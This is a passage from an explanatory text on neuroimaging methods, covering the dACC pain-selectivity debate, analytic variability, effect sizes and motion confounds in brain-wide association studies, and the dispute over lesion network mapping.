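The same exchange produced three definitions of "selective". Under the strong one, pain and only pain activates the dACC. Lieberman and Eisenberger said that nobody uses the word this way, and that they had meant only that pain activates the dACC more reliably than the other processes of interest do. They would have been content with "preferentially activated" in the title. Yarkoni objected that this weaker definition lets researchers get the result they want by choosing which processes to compare. He proposed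 calling a region selective for a function if it is robustly associated with that function and only negligibly with every other readily available candidate, provided the researchers have made a proper effort to include the main candidates from the literature.

The claim fails Yarkoni's test but passes the weak one. By the end of the dispute, both sides accepted that the region responds preferentially to pain over some alternatives, though most readers would have taken the title to claim more. The evidence shows that the region's activity carries some information about pain, but not that the region is specific to pain.

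### The same name for different places

When Lieberman and Eisenberger entered the term "dACC" into Neurosynth's forward analysis, the strongest response lay outside the anatomical dACC, in the supplementary motor area just above it. They concluded that many researchers had mislabelled this area as the dACC, and that some functions attributed to the dACC belonged to the supplementary motor area instead. They cited Yarkoni's own 2011 paper on Neurosynth as one example, and Yarkoni admitted the mistake.

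He pointed out that the reverse map for "dACC" falls inside the correct boundaries, so researchers as a group seem to know where it is. But the social exclusion study had reported its "dACC" activity at a place where Neurosynth's leading terms are "SMA" (the supplementary motor area) and "motor", and where pain has no significant association. In 2015 Lieberman and Eisenberger supported their account of rejection with a later meta-analysis, whose strongest response was in the part of the dACC associated with pain. The two peaks are about three centimetres apart, but readers who see only the name would take the second result for a replication of the first.

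This is common. *False-positive neuroimaging* (Hong, Yoo and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 135 fMRI papers that claimed to have replicated an earlier finding. Of these, 42.2% gave no quantitative evidence, such as peak coordinates, and only 14.1% tested exact coordinates or a pattern of activity specified in advance. Among the papers that reported peaks, 42.9% of the "replicated" findings lay more than 15 millimetres from the original.

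Fifteen millimetres is five or more voxels in a typical scan. Peaks this far apart can still come from a successful replication, because noise and smoothing move peaks and one function may cover a wide area. The dACC, as Lieberman and Eisenberger define it, is about 30 millimetres long from front to back. But different parts of it have different leading terms, so two peaks within it may have little in common. In a small structure such as the amygdala, which is one to two centimetres across, a shift of 15 millimetres would usually put the peak outside.

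Hong and colleagues trace the problem to researchers collecting data for each voxel but stating their hypotheses about named regions. Activity in any of a large number of different sets of voxels can count as confirming a prediction of "amygdala activity". The analyst can therefore name the region in advance and still choose the voxels after seeing the map.

### Seventy analyses of one experiment

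Besides naming a region, researchers choose how to correct for head movement, how much to smooth the images, how to model the task, which threshold to use and which result to emphasise. Psychologists call this flexibility "researcher degrees of freedom". It differs from circular analysis because each choice may be defensible and the selected effect may even hold up in separate data. It becomes a problem when researchers choose the option that gives the best-looking result and report only that one.

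In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. They scanned 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. Seventy teams used the same data to test the same nine hypotheses about three named brain regions. The hypotheses predicted, for example, that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, would rise with the possible gain, or that amygdala activity would rise with the possible loss. Each team analysed the data in its usual way and gave a yes-or-no verdict on every hypothesis.

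No two teams used the same sequence of steps. One hypothesis was that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex would fall as the possible loss grew, and 84% of teams reported a significant effect in one of the two groups of participants. About 6% of teams reported an effect for the three hypotheses about the amygdala, and between 21% and 37% did for the other five hypotheses. Averaged over all nine, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, compared with 50% for an even split.

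An unthresholded map gives a value for every voxel, significant or not. Most teams' unthresholded maps correlated strongly with one another, even when the teams reached opposite conclusions. A minority of maps differed substantially, in some cases because of how a team had modelled the task. When the researchers combined the maps across teams, they found significant agreement about which regions were active.

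Much of the disagreement thus arose late, when teams used a continuous map to give a yes-or-no answer about a named region. If a region's response is near the usual threshold, a slightly smoother image or a slightly different correction can push it above the threshold, and a wider boundary can count nearby activity as part of the region. Smoother images did go with more positive answers in this study. These differences could arise without carelessness, and the teams had no obvious reason to want a positive answer.

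An analyst who wants to support a hypothesis can improve the odds by trying several analyses. If 30% of reasonable analyses support the hypothesis, someone who tries five has an 83% chance of finding at least one that does, assuming that the analyses succeed or fail independently. The real chance would be lower because analyses of the same data tend to agree, but it would still be well above 30%. If only the successful analysis were published, readers could not tell it from one planned from the start.

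Lieberman and Eisenberger were open about their choices, and some of them, such as the lenient threshold, worked against their conclusion. But their comparison still depended on where they drew the region's boundary, which eight points they examined, which three rival terms they compared with pain, and which statistic they used. Yarkoni used essentially the same database with whole-region maps, a longer list of terms and probabilities based on actual frequencies, and his results were much less clear-cut.

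### Whether a region has one function

Wager and colleagues doubt an assumption behind the statistical arguments, that the dACC has a single function to find. They estimate that the region contains about 550 million neurons and argue that no label of one or two words could describe them all. Single-cell recordings have found some neurons that respond to attention, movement, emotion or expected reward, and only a small minority related to pain. *The Integration of Negative Affect, Pain, and Cognitive Control* (Shackman, Salomons and colleagues, 2011) had already challenged the idea that separate subdivisions of the cingulate handle emotion, pain and control.

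Lieberman and Eisenberger were not wholly committed to a pain module either. At the end of their paper, in what they call its most speculative part, they suggest that the dACC responds to threats to lasting survival goals, while the supplementary motor area handles temporary goals such as following task rules in a laboratory. They cite studies in which hunger, thirst, breathlessness and social rejection activated the dACC. But hunger, thirst and breathlessness were not terms in Neurosynth, so this part of their case relies on forward inference, the kind of evidence they had set out to replace. A region that responds to all of these is also not selective for pain in any ordinary sense.

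Researchers could keep looking for a single function but describe it more abstractly. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, propose starting from the region instead of from a favoured mental process. Researchers would collect all the tasks that activate the region, add how its features vary with behaviour across large groups of people, and ask which underlying operation could explain the whole profile. On this view, the many things that activate the dACC are clues to what it computes. "Pain" and "conflict" are names of situations in which people need that computation, and may not describe it well.

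Yarkoni favours an anatomical model by Brent Vogt and colleagues that divides the region into a rear part for orienting the body and a front part for fear and avoidance, with considerable overlap. Pain prompts both kinds of response, which would explain why it activates so much of the dACC even if no part is selective for it. The model allows for mixed populations of cells within each part, and its proponents present it as an approximation.

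In *A contextualist approach to functional localization in the brain* (2016), the philosopher of neuroscience Daniel Burnston argues that what a brain area does can vary with the circumstances, so researchers shouldn't demand one function that holds in all of them. They can still localise functions by saying what the area does in which circumstances. His main example comes from visual areas, where localisation is best established. The middle temporal area is best known for responding to motion, but its cells also carry information about depth. Burnston concludes that the area contributes to different perceptual tasks under different conditions, and that its pattern of contributions still distinguishes it from its neighbours.

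Someone who insists on a single function can keep making the label vaguer until it covers every result, and "survival-relevant goals" may already be close to that point, while someone who thinks the function varies with context can excuse any failed prediction by saying that the context had changed. Supporters of either view can guard against this by stating beforehand what the region should do in a situation that nobody has tested. A supporter of the survival account would have to name new threats that should activate the dACC and equally demanding tasks that should not. Someone who thinks the function varies would have to say which features of a task switch the region from one role to another. Researchers can use Neurosynth to generate such predictions, but not to test them well, because its studies were not designed to vary one process while holding everything else constant. Wager and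 colleagues call for controlled experiments that look within the dACC for signals shared by several processes and signals specific to one. They cite one such study from 2014, which found separable patterns for physical pain and social rejection within the region that both activate.

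## Brain-wide association studies: linking differences between people to places in the brain

Brain-wide association studies compare people, whereas the studies of pain and the dACC mostly compared conditions, such as a painful stimulus and a harmless one. Researchers measure a trait, such as intelligence or anxiety, and some property of the brain at thousands of locations. At each location, they calculate the correlation between the two across people. The correlations in the "voodoo" dispute came from small studies of this general kind.

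An association study measures existing differences between people, whereas an experimenter can control the conditions and compare the same person across them. Researchers running an association study can't choose how much the volunteers differ in the trait being studied. The volunteers also differ in age, income and restlessness, any of which may produce a correlation between the trait and a brain measurement.

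Two especially common brain measures are cortical thickness and resting-state functional connectivity. The second is the correlation between the fMRI signals of two regions over several minutes while a person lies in the scanner with no task. In a connectivity study, the "place" is a pair of regions whose signals rise and fall together, whether or not nerve fibres join them directly.

### Effect sizes in 50,000 people

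*Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) measured how strong these correlations are. It combined three of the largest collections of scans, from about 50,000 people in all: the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, with 11,874 American children aged 9 and 10; the Human Connectome Project, with 1,200 young adults; and UK Biobank, with 35,735 people aged 40 to 69. By comparison, the median imaging study had about 25 participants.

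Their main analysis used 3,928 ABCD children who had kept still for at least eight minutes of scanning. They correlated 41 psychological and demographic measures with cortical thickness and connectivity at several levels of detail, producing about 11 million correlations. The median strength was 0.01. The strongest 1% exceeded 0.06, a correlation that explains 0.36% of the variation in a trait. The largest correlation that replicated in a second sample was 0.16, which explains 2.6%. The strongest correlations shrank slightly after the researchers adjusted for family income, ethnicity and similar differences. The other two collections gave similar results for cognitive ability when the researchers compared samples of equal size.

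Poor measurement explains only part of this weakness. In the ABCD data, the reliability was 0.48 for connectivity and 0.90 for the cognitive tests. By the formula from the "voodoo" dispute, an observed correlation of 0.06 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.09 (0.06/√(0.48 × 0.90)).

Marek and colleagues tested how often findings replicate by drawing pairs of equal-sized samples, at various sizes, and checking whether a correlation that was significant in the first was also significant, with the same sign, in the second. At p < 0.05, about 5% of replications succeeded with fewer than 500 people and 25% with 1,964. Even with 1,000 people, studies missed at least three quarters of the associations present in the full sample, and half of the significant correlations were at least twice as large as they should have been. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation among the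 strongest 1%, researchers would need about 2,200 people at p < 0.05, or about 9,500 after correcting for the number of tests.

The strongest tenth of the associations were spread across both sensorimotor and association cortex, so the study did not link a trait to one place, even with a very large sample. Marek and colleagues limited their conclusion to studies of differences between people. They noted that experiments with tasks, lesions or repeated scans of the same person often produce much larger effects and have replicated with small samples.

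### What a study of 25 people would report

Suppose the true correlation between a trait and a connection is 0.06 and researchers scan 25 people. An estimate reaches p < 0.05, by the formula for t given earlier, only if it is above about 0.40 or below about −0.40. Any significant estimate must therefore be more than six times the size of the true correlation.

If 1,000 teams ran this study, about 46 would find a significant positive correlation and 12 a significant negative one. If journals published only significant results, readers would see 58 papers. The correlations in them would average about 0.47 in strength, and one in five would have the wrong sign. A connection unrelated to the trait would have produced about 50 papers, so a significant result in such a small study is almost no evidence that the connection and the trait are related.

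The location of a reported association is as unreliable as its size. Suppose each team tests 1,000 independent locations, of which ten have a true correlation of 0.06 with the trait and the rest have none. Each team should expect about 50 significant locations, and on average fewer than one of these will be among the ten. Two teams' lists will share only two or three locations, mostly by chance. If each team publishes its strongest result, one may place the trait in the frontal lobe and the other in the parietal lobe, even though both sampled the same population and neither miscalculated. Reviewers may then look for a psychological explanation for a disagreement caused by sampling variation.

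Correcting for 1,000 tests would require a correlation of about 0.7. Most teams would then rightly report nothing, but the few that reported a correlation would overstate a true correlation of 0.06 nearly twelvefold. Marek and colleagues call this a paradox, because the stricter threshold selects the most inflated results, which are the least likely to recur. They also found that correction lowered the replication rate, though partly because they required the second sample to pass the same strict threshold.

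Kharabian Masouleh, Eickhoff and colleagues (2019) observed this scatter in real data in *Empirical examination of the replicability of associations between brain structure and psychological variables*. They searched the whole brain for associations between grey matter volume and 36 psychological scores, using 100 random subsamples of healthy adults at each of three sizes. For most scores, more than 90% of the searches found no significant association. A test of perceptual reasoning produced findings most often, with at least one significant cluster in 83 of the 100 largest subsamples (326 people each), but more than half of the significant voxels appeared in fewer than 10 subsamples. On average, two of these subsamples shared about 70% of their members, so independent studies would presumably agree even less.

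The method could find stable locations when the effect was strong. When age replaced the test score, more than half of the significant voxels recurred in over 90 of the 100 largest subsamples. In patients from a study of Alzheimer's disease, analyses of a memory score found significant clusters in 84% of subsamples. The conflicting locations for healthy people's test scores therefore reflect weak associations more than a general failure of brain measurement.

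Small studies remain common. Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker (2026), in *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, reviewed 515 studies from that year and found a median of 101 participants. With a sample that size, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.20 to be significant. Researchers reported at least one significant association in 96% of the studies, but reported one they had registered in advance in only 2.3%. Anyone who tests many associations will probably find a significant one, so the 96% doesn't prove selective reporting.

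A failed replication does not show that a trait has no basis in the brain. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* makes this point about personality and recommends caution with whole-brain searches.

### Prediction from many measurements at once

Researchers can also combine thousands of weak correlations in one multivariate model, which predicts a person's score from a weighted sum of the measurements. In Marek and colleagues' data, the best single connection had a correlation of 0.16 with crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge such as vocabulary), while predictions from all the connections together had a correlation of 0.39 in people not used to fit the model.

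A model with so many weights can also fit chance patterns in its sample. On average, the models' predictions correlated at 0.46 with the scores of the people used to build them, but only at 0.17 with the scores of new people. Marek and colleagues concluded that multivariate studies need thousands of people too.

Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, objected that the 0.46 was not a valid estimate. Without proper checks, a model "predicted" even randomly shuffled scores at about 0.5. The usual safeguard is cross-validation, in which researchers build the model on most of the sample, test it on the rest, and repeat until everyone has been in a test group. Using cross-validation and a different algorithm, they replicably predicted five of six characteristics in samples of 75 to 500 people from the Human Connectome Project. They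 agreed that studies testing one brain location at a time need large samples.

The original team responded in *Reply to: Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues, 2023). They pointed out that one of the six characteristics was age and that the others were related cognitive tests, which are easier to predict than most traits. They ran their critics' code on 64 combinations of trait and brain measure in the more varied ABCD sample. When they used 1,000 people to build the model, 31% of the combinations replicated, compared with 14% for 500 people and none for 75. They also cited a competition to detect autism from scans, in which the entries with the best cross-validation results did worse on data the organisers had withheld. Researchers who keep adjusting a model until its cross-validated score improves can overfit it to the test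 groups as well.

Both sides were partly right. A few hundred people can be enough to predict general cognitive ability in a uniform group with long scans, but that result says little about predicting mental health symptoms in a varied population. Cross-validation is also useful outside multivariate models. *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies* applies it to associations between body mass index and single brain locations, and reports that it exposes inflated effects in small samples.

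A model may predict reliably long before its map of weights is stable, so successful prediction would not have settled where in the brain a trait belongs. In Marek and colleagues' analysis, the models' weights still varied between samples of about 2,000 people. Spisak and colleagues pointed out that models of temporary states such as pain can predict well after training on as few as 20 people, and that a larger sample mainly improves the estimate of the weight at each location.

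### Larger effects without more people

The correlation between a trait and a brain measure depends on how widely the trait varies in the sample. If b is the change in the brain measure per unit of the trait, σ is the spread of the trait, and s is the spread of everything else that affects the brain measure, then

r = bσ / √(b²σ² + s²).

When r is small, doubling σ almost doubles r. A correlation of 0.06 becomes about 0.12, and a study needs roughly a quarter as many people. The link between the brain and the trait is easier to detect but no stronger, since b is unchanged.

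Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, tested this with 63 datasets and 77,695 scans. In UK Biobank, weighting samples towards the youngest and oldest people, rather than those near the middle of the age range, raised the standardised effect of age on total grey matter by 60%. It also reduced the number of people needed for 80% replicability from about 200 to fewer than 100. In data from older adults, scanning each person a second time increased the effect of age by 156%, while further scans added little.

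Age is a favourable example, because it affects the brain more strongly than most psychological traits do. Repeated scans can also change the question from whether anxious children have different brains to whether a child's brain changes as her anxiety rises. Kang and colleagues warn that common statistical models assume the two effects are equal, which can reduce both the effect size and the chance of replication.

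Another option is to scan each person for longer. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, modelled the accuracy of predictions for 76 traits and other characteristics in nine datasets. In their model, one source of error shrinks as the number of people grows, and another shrinks as the total scanning time across all people grows. The second is larger for scans of up to 20 minutes, so doubling the length of each scan improves accuracy nearly as much as doubling the number of people. For longer scans, adding people helps more. For example, a model of cognitive ability built on 200 people with 14-minute scans had an accuracy of 0.33. Increasing the sample to 700 people raised it to 0.45, whereas increasing the scan length to 58 minutes raised it only to 0.40.

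Because each participant also costs money to recruit and test, 30-minute scans were on average the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy, saving 22% compared with 10-minute scans. McIntosh (2026), in *Commentary on Ooi et al. 2025*, welcomed the result but argued that it leaves a conceptual problem. The studies treat connectivity as a stable trait, like height, although the brain keeps moving between states. A longer scan gives a more precise average but doesn't show whether people differ in the states themselves or in how their brains move between them.

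### Head motion

A larger sample reduces chance error, but it makes a confounded correlation look more certain. With 7,000 people, a correlation of 0.06 that comes entirely from head movement is highly significant, and it will probably replicate in any other sample where the trait is correlated with movement. Movements of less than a millimetre alter fMRI signals and tend to weaken the measured connectivity between distant regions. Some researchers concluded that autism reduces long-distance connectivity when the autistic participants had simply moved more.

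Kay, Montez and colleagues (2025), in *Motion impact score for detecting spurious brain-behavior associations*, compared movement with 45 traits in 7,270 ABCD children. After standard data cleaning, movement was more strongly related to measured connectivity than any trait was. Its strongest correlation with a connection was 0.10, compared with 0.06 for parental income, the highest of the traits. Movement also correlated with 39 of the 45 traits.

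To test whether movement affected a particular association, Kay and colleagues divided each child's scan into moments with more and less movement. A trait such as body mass index does not change during a scan, so its association with connectivity should be the same in both halves. If the association differs, something that accompanies movement has affected it. By this test, movement inflated the associations of 19 traits (42%) and weakened those of 17 (38%), with some traits affected in both ways, even though the analyses had already adjusted for each child's average movement. The researchers also could not use the strength of a trait's correlation with movement to identify the inflated associations.

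The usual remedy is censoring, or discarding the moments when the head moved more than a set distance. With a limit of 0.2 millimetres, only one trait, height, still had inflated associations, but the number with weakened associations did not fall. A limit of 0.1 millimetres removed 36% of the children and changed the majority from boys to girls. Reducing the effects of motion in this way can therefore bias the sample. *Excessive data censoring in fMRI undermines individual precision and weakens brain-behavior associations* (2026) reports that discarding too much data also makes each person's measurements less precise.

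Kay and colleagues accept that some of the brain differences that accompany movement may be real, since the tendency to move is partly heritable and may have causes in the brain. But they think it implausible that real differences related to movement would exceed those related to every other trait they examined.

### Why a predictive model does not show location

Researchers often map the weights of a successful model and treat the places with the largest weights as the ones that matter for the trait. This fails because a model can give a large weight to a measurement that is unrelated to the trait but helps cancel noise in another measurement. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explained this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014).

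*Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health scores in the ABCD study* offers a simple example with two connections. Let y be a person's score on a cognitive test and m the effect of head motion, and suppose that the two are unrelated. The first connection measures x₁ = y − m, the score contaminated by motion. The second measures x₂ = m, motion alone. The perfect model is

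ŷ = 1 × x₁ + 1 × x₂ = (y − m) + m = y.

For a person with a score of 10 and a motion effect of 3, the connections measure 7 and 3, which add up to 10. Both have a weight of one, so a map of the weights would show them as equally important for cognition, although the second contains no information about cognition. If the second connection had recorded motion at a third of the strength, x₂ = m/3, the model would have needed a weight of 3 to cancel the noise, and the map would have shown the second connection as three times as important as the first.

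Removing a connection from the model does not expose the error. If y and m vary equally, removing the second connection lowers the correlation between predicted and actual scores from 1 to 0.71. The model needs that connection to predict the score perfectly, but this does not show that the brain uses it to produce the score. The same caution applies to sparse probes, which predict a property from a few selected neurons of a language model.

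To correct this, Haufe and colleagues calculate how each measurement varies with the model's output, ŷ. In the example, the first connection has a positive covariance with ŷ, and the second has zero covariance because motion is unrelated to the score. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives its own version of the example and explains that the transformed map correctly shows the second connection as unrelated to the behaviour.

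This corrects the interpretation of the weights but does not remove confounding. In Kay and colleagues' data, children with higher scores for matrix reasoning, a test of solving visual patterns, tended to move less (correlation −0.12). If y and m were related in this way, the second connection would vary with the prediction and appear on the transformed map, even though it measured only motion.

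## Lesion network mapping: one brain network found for many disorders

Brain injuries can give more direct evidence than association studies, because a patient who begins to stutter after a stroke probably stutters because of the stroke. But lesions that cause the same symptom are often in different places in different patients. *Lesion network mapping for symptom localization* (Joutsa, Corp and Fox, 2022) reviews a method that deals with this variation by assigning the symptom to a brain circuit instead of a single region. According to *Functional and structural lesion network mapping in neurological and psychiatric disorders*, the underlying hypothesis is that a lesion anywhere in a symptom's network can cause the symptom.

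In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues argued in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* that the method yields much the same network for almost any set of lesions. If they are right, the published network for addiction is a spurious localisation in the strict sense, because lesions unrelated to addiction would have produced a similar one.

### From lesions to a network

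Most of the patients in these studies never have a functional scan. Researchers need only the position of each lesion, and work in three steps:

1. They place each patient's lesion on a standard brain, so that a given voxel means the same location in everyone.
2. They take resting-state scans of healthy people, often 1,000 of them, and measure what the lesioned tissue is normally connected to. In each healthy person, they average the signal over the voxels that the lesion would cover and correlate it with the signal in every other voxel. A t-test across the 1,000 people turns these correlations into one map for each lesion.
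3. They combine the patients' maps, either by averaging them or by keeping the voxels connected to a set share of the lesions, such as 75%.

Two patients' lesions may be in different lobes but both be connected to a third place that neither lesion touches, and the combined map will show that place. Researchers can apply the method to old case reports and use the map to help choose where to aim a magnetic coil or an implanted electrode. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* reported that more than 200 studies and at least seven ongoing clinical trials rely on such maps. The studies cover conditions and traits as different as depression and religious fundamentalism.

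In the second step, researchers often count a voxel as connected if |t| > 7. This threshold is less strict than it looks because t, like the z-scores in the pain dispute, grows with sample size. With 1,000 people and a standard deviation of 0.2 between them, an average correlation of only 0.045 gives t = 0.045/(0.2/√1,000), or about 7.1. When van den Heuvel and colleagues ran 50 invented lesions through the standard software, an average of 64% of voxels passed. Cohen and Fox (2020), in *Reply*, had already acknowledged that the threshold and the number of healthy people are researcher degrees of freedom.

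Some studies change the third step. About 16% of the studies in the critics' survey correlated the connections with patients' symptom scores, and about 11% compared groups of patients with different levels of symptoms. These versions matter for the dispute because the main mathematical objection applies to simple averaging.

### How similar the published networks are

Martijn van den Heuvel told The Transmitter that when he tried lesion network mapping on schizophrenia in December 2024, he noticed that the published network for psychosis resembled those for addiction and depression. His team then found 201 papers on the method and re-analysed 102 networks from 72 of them. The insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the frontal cortex kept recurring, and some regions appeared in up to 74% of the networks. The network for post-traumatic stress disorder correlated at 0.73 with one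 for cognitive decline in Parkinson's disease, and the networks for amnesia and psychosis correlated at 0.80.

Across all 102 networks, the correlation between two maps averaged 0.40 in absolute value, with a standard deviation of 0.25. This measure ignores sign, so it counts a map and its exact opposite as alike. Even so, the average is well short of the "nearly identical network map" in The Transmitter's summary. Two maps shared about 22% of their variation on average (0.40² + 0.25²). A typical network correlated above 0.6 with 24 of the others, roughly a quarter. A large group of maps were therefore very similar, but many others differed.

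### Why smooth maps correlate by chance

Two unrelated brain maps can resemble each other because neighbouring places in the brain tend to have similar values, a property called spatial autocorrelation. If a map had 1,000 independent regions, a correlation of about 0.06 with another map would be significant at p < 0.05. But if the map consists of about 20 smooth patches, there are only about 20 independent comparisons between the two maps, and a correlation of up to 0.44 would not be significant.

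A spin test accounts for this. The cortex is a folded sheet, so software can inflate each hemisphere into a sphere with the map on its surface. Researchers rotate the sphere by a random amount and correlate the rotated map with the second map, which stays in place. Rotation moves the map's patches without changing their size or smoothness. Researchers repeat this perhaps 10,000 times, and the p value is the share of rotations in which the rotated map matched the second map at least as well as the original did.

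The thalamus and other deep structures are not part of the cortical sheet, so a rotation can't move them. Van den Heuvel and colleagues therefore also used BrainSMASH, a program that generates random maps with the same smoothness as a real one. Under both tests, the networks for addiction, migraine, stuttering and disrupted agency (the feeling that one's actions are not one's own) were more similar than smoothness could explain (p < 0.001).

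But a significant spin test does not show that the disorders have a common biology, because both maps come from the same healthy people's connections, and a rotated map is often a pattern that the method could never have produced. To find out what the lesions contribute, researchers have to change the lesions and rerun the whole method.

Van den Heuvel and colleagues took the lesions that had disrupted patients' sense of agency, rotated them to random places on the cortex 1,000 times and made a new network each time. The new networks had a median correlation of 0.75 with the original, although the lowest was 0.06. When the team used completely random sites instead, the median was 0.84. They also took a network based on smokers whose addiction ended after a brain lesion, and replaced the smokers' lesions with 100 lesions from patients with various disorders. The new network had a correlation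 of 0.93 with the original. The correlation was 0.71 with 100 synthetic lesions and 0.48 in one example with rotated lesions.

They also kept the lesions but scrambled the connections, changing which regions were connected while preserving each region's number of connections. Four networks made from the scrambled data still correlated with the originals at 0.66 to 0.94. Much of each map therefore depended on how well connected each region is overall, rather than on which regions it is connected to.

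### Why averaging gives the same map

Writing the method as a formula shows why. Suppose the brain has R regions, and let C(i, r) be the average correlation between regions i and r in the healthy people. These numbers form a matrix C with one row for each region. The matrix is the same for everyone who uses the same healthy scans.

If a patient's lesion fills region i, the patient's map is row i of C. If it covers several regions, the map is the average of their rows. Adding up the patients' maps gives

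map(r) = Σₛ (1/|mₛ|) Σ_{i in mₛ} C(i, r),

where mₛ is the set of regions damaged in patient s and |mₛ| is their number. Dividing by the number of patients changes the scale of the map but not its shape. The disorder affects the result only through the choice of rows.

This formula replaces the t-tests with simple averages, but van den Heuvel and colleagues found that it reproduced the standard software's maps with a mean correlation of 0.96. It also cut the computing time for 50 lesions from 10–12 hours to less than 10 seconds.

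An invented brain with four regions shows the effect:

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Region 1** | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| **Region 2** | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| **Region 3** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| **Region 4** | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Two patients have disorder X, one with a lesion in region 1 and the other in region 2. Adding the rows for those regions gives the map (1.4, 1.4, 0.8, 0.6). Two other patients have disorder Y, with lesions in regions 3 and 4, and their map is (0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5). The two disorders have no lesion site in common, yet their maps correlate at 0.80. Disorder Y's map is highest in region 1, where neither patient with disorder Y has damage. A researcher might propose region 1 as a treatment target for both disorders.

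Both maps also resemble the row sums, with correlations of 0.99 for X and 0.89 for Y. A region's row sum, or degree, measures how strongly it is connected to the brain as a whole. As a study adds patients with lesions scattered evenly over the brain, the average of the selected rows approaches the average of all the rows. In the real matrix, the correlation between the map and the row sums was more than 0.44 with ten scattered lesions. With 20 to 25 lesions, a typical number for a study, the correlation was more than 0.62.

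The result is different when the lesions cluster. If every patient with disorder Y had a lesion in region 4, the map would be row 4, which has a correlation of −0.11 with the row sums. Similarly, about half of the lesions in the amnesia study were in the thalamus, and the amnesia network correlated at only 0.12 with the row sums. By the spin test, 78 of the 102 published networks were significantly related to the row sums.

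Van den Heuvel and colleagues also described the matrix C by nine general properties, including the row sums and the main groups of regions that are active together. These properties accounted for an average of 93% of the variation in the networks they tested, and they concluded that the maps contain no substantive information beyond them. This doesn't follow, because two disorders could have different mixtures of the nine properties, just as colours on a screen differ in their proportions of red, green and blue light. Any map made by adding rows of C will consist largely of C's main patterns, even a correct map of a network that causes a symptom.

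The mathematics shows that the usual map for scattered lesions is not evidence of a network specific to the disorder, or of a shared vulnerability to many disorders. Synthetic lesions with no associated symptoms produce the same map. Well-connected regions may well still play a part in many disorders.

### Weighting by symptoms and contrasting groups

In the symptom-weighted version, researchers multiply each patient's map by a standardised symptom score before adding the maps. These scores are positive for patients with above-average symptoms, negative for those below average, and add up to zero. Anything common to all the maps therefore cancels out, so the proof about row sums does not apply.

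Suppose four patients have one lesion each, in regions 1 to 4. If the patients with lesions in regions 1 and 3 have severe symptoms (a score of +1) and the other two have mild ones (−1), the weighted sum is (0.8, −0.6, 1.7, −1.5), which has a correlation of 0.20 with the row sums. If the patients with lesions in regions 1 and 2 have the severe symptoms instead, the weighted sum is (0.6, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1) and the correlation is 0.91. The full method also divides by the spread of the values at each place, but the scores affect the map with or without that step. With simple averaging, all four patients would contribute equally and the map would be the row sums whatever their symptoms.

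For this version, the critics argue that a few strong patterns account for much of the real matrix, so even random symptom scores will tend to produce some mixture of those patterns. Published symptom-weighted networks had correlations of 0.77 to 0.89 in magnitude with the strongest pattern, the first principal component. The nine general properties explained 79% of the variation in these networks, somewhat less than for the averaged maps. The maps therefore tend to be similar, but they are not mathematically guaranteed to be the same.

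Independent evidence supports the critics. Janine Bijsterbosch of Washington University in St. Louis and her colleagues posted a preprint in March showing that symptom-based maps for unrelated conditions also converge on a similar pattern (Askham, 2026, *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*). Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critique for the journal, thinks the shared pattern may itself be interesting, but she says the original criticism stands because the maps are more similar than researchers might have expected.

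In the contrast version, researchers compare the patients' maps with those of people who have lesions but not the symptom. Many studies also use this comparison to test whether an averaged map is specific to the symptom. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* used 716 lesions from 22 other syndromes as controls. *Lesion-related epilepsy maps to a common brain network* compared 76 lesions from stroke patients who had epilepsy with 625 control lesions. *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application* used a more demanding design, comparing 21 lesions that caused bodily symptoms with 97 that did not, and separately with randomly placed lesions of the same size.

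Van den Heuvel and colleagues consider the specificity test largely redundant. A mixed collection of control lesions produces a map close to the row sums, so the test checks the same signal again, against the row sums instead of zero. But proponents want this comparison, because it subtracts the pattern that almost any lesions would produce.

The critics also simulated sets of 50 lesions that had caused no symptoms, with some of the lesions in each set clustered in a randomly chosen region, and ran the usual tests. At an overlap of 0.16, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), 64% of the sets produced a significant network. Above 0.25, 97% did. The tests correctly detected that these lesions weren't scattered like the controls, but an ordinary map of the lesions would have shown that too. Real lesions cluster for many reasons, including the layout of the arteries in which strokes occur.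 A significant result therefore shows that the patients' lesions have unusual connections, but not that those connections caused the symptom.

### The proponents' reanalysis

Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox of Harvard Medical School, who use the method extensively, responded in February 2026 with the preprint *The methodological foundations of lesion network mapping remain sound*. Askham reports that they reanalysed their data with neuroimaging statisticians to test whether the findings are specific to each disorder or a product of flawed mathematics. Siddiqi said the results seemed to validate the method and that the critique rested on wrong assumptions about how researchers apply it. In particular, he said van den Heuvel's team had not applied the specificity tests that his own group uses to deal with overlap between maps.

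That complaint is not entirely right, because the critics did simulate specificity tests and compare many of the maps with random lesions. Van den Heuvel says more testing cannot solve a problem that comes from deriving every network from a single connectivity matrix. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London, accepts the concern about overlap but argues that the critics did not conclusively show that the maps contain no information about individual conditions.

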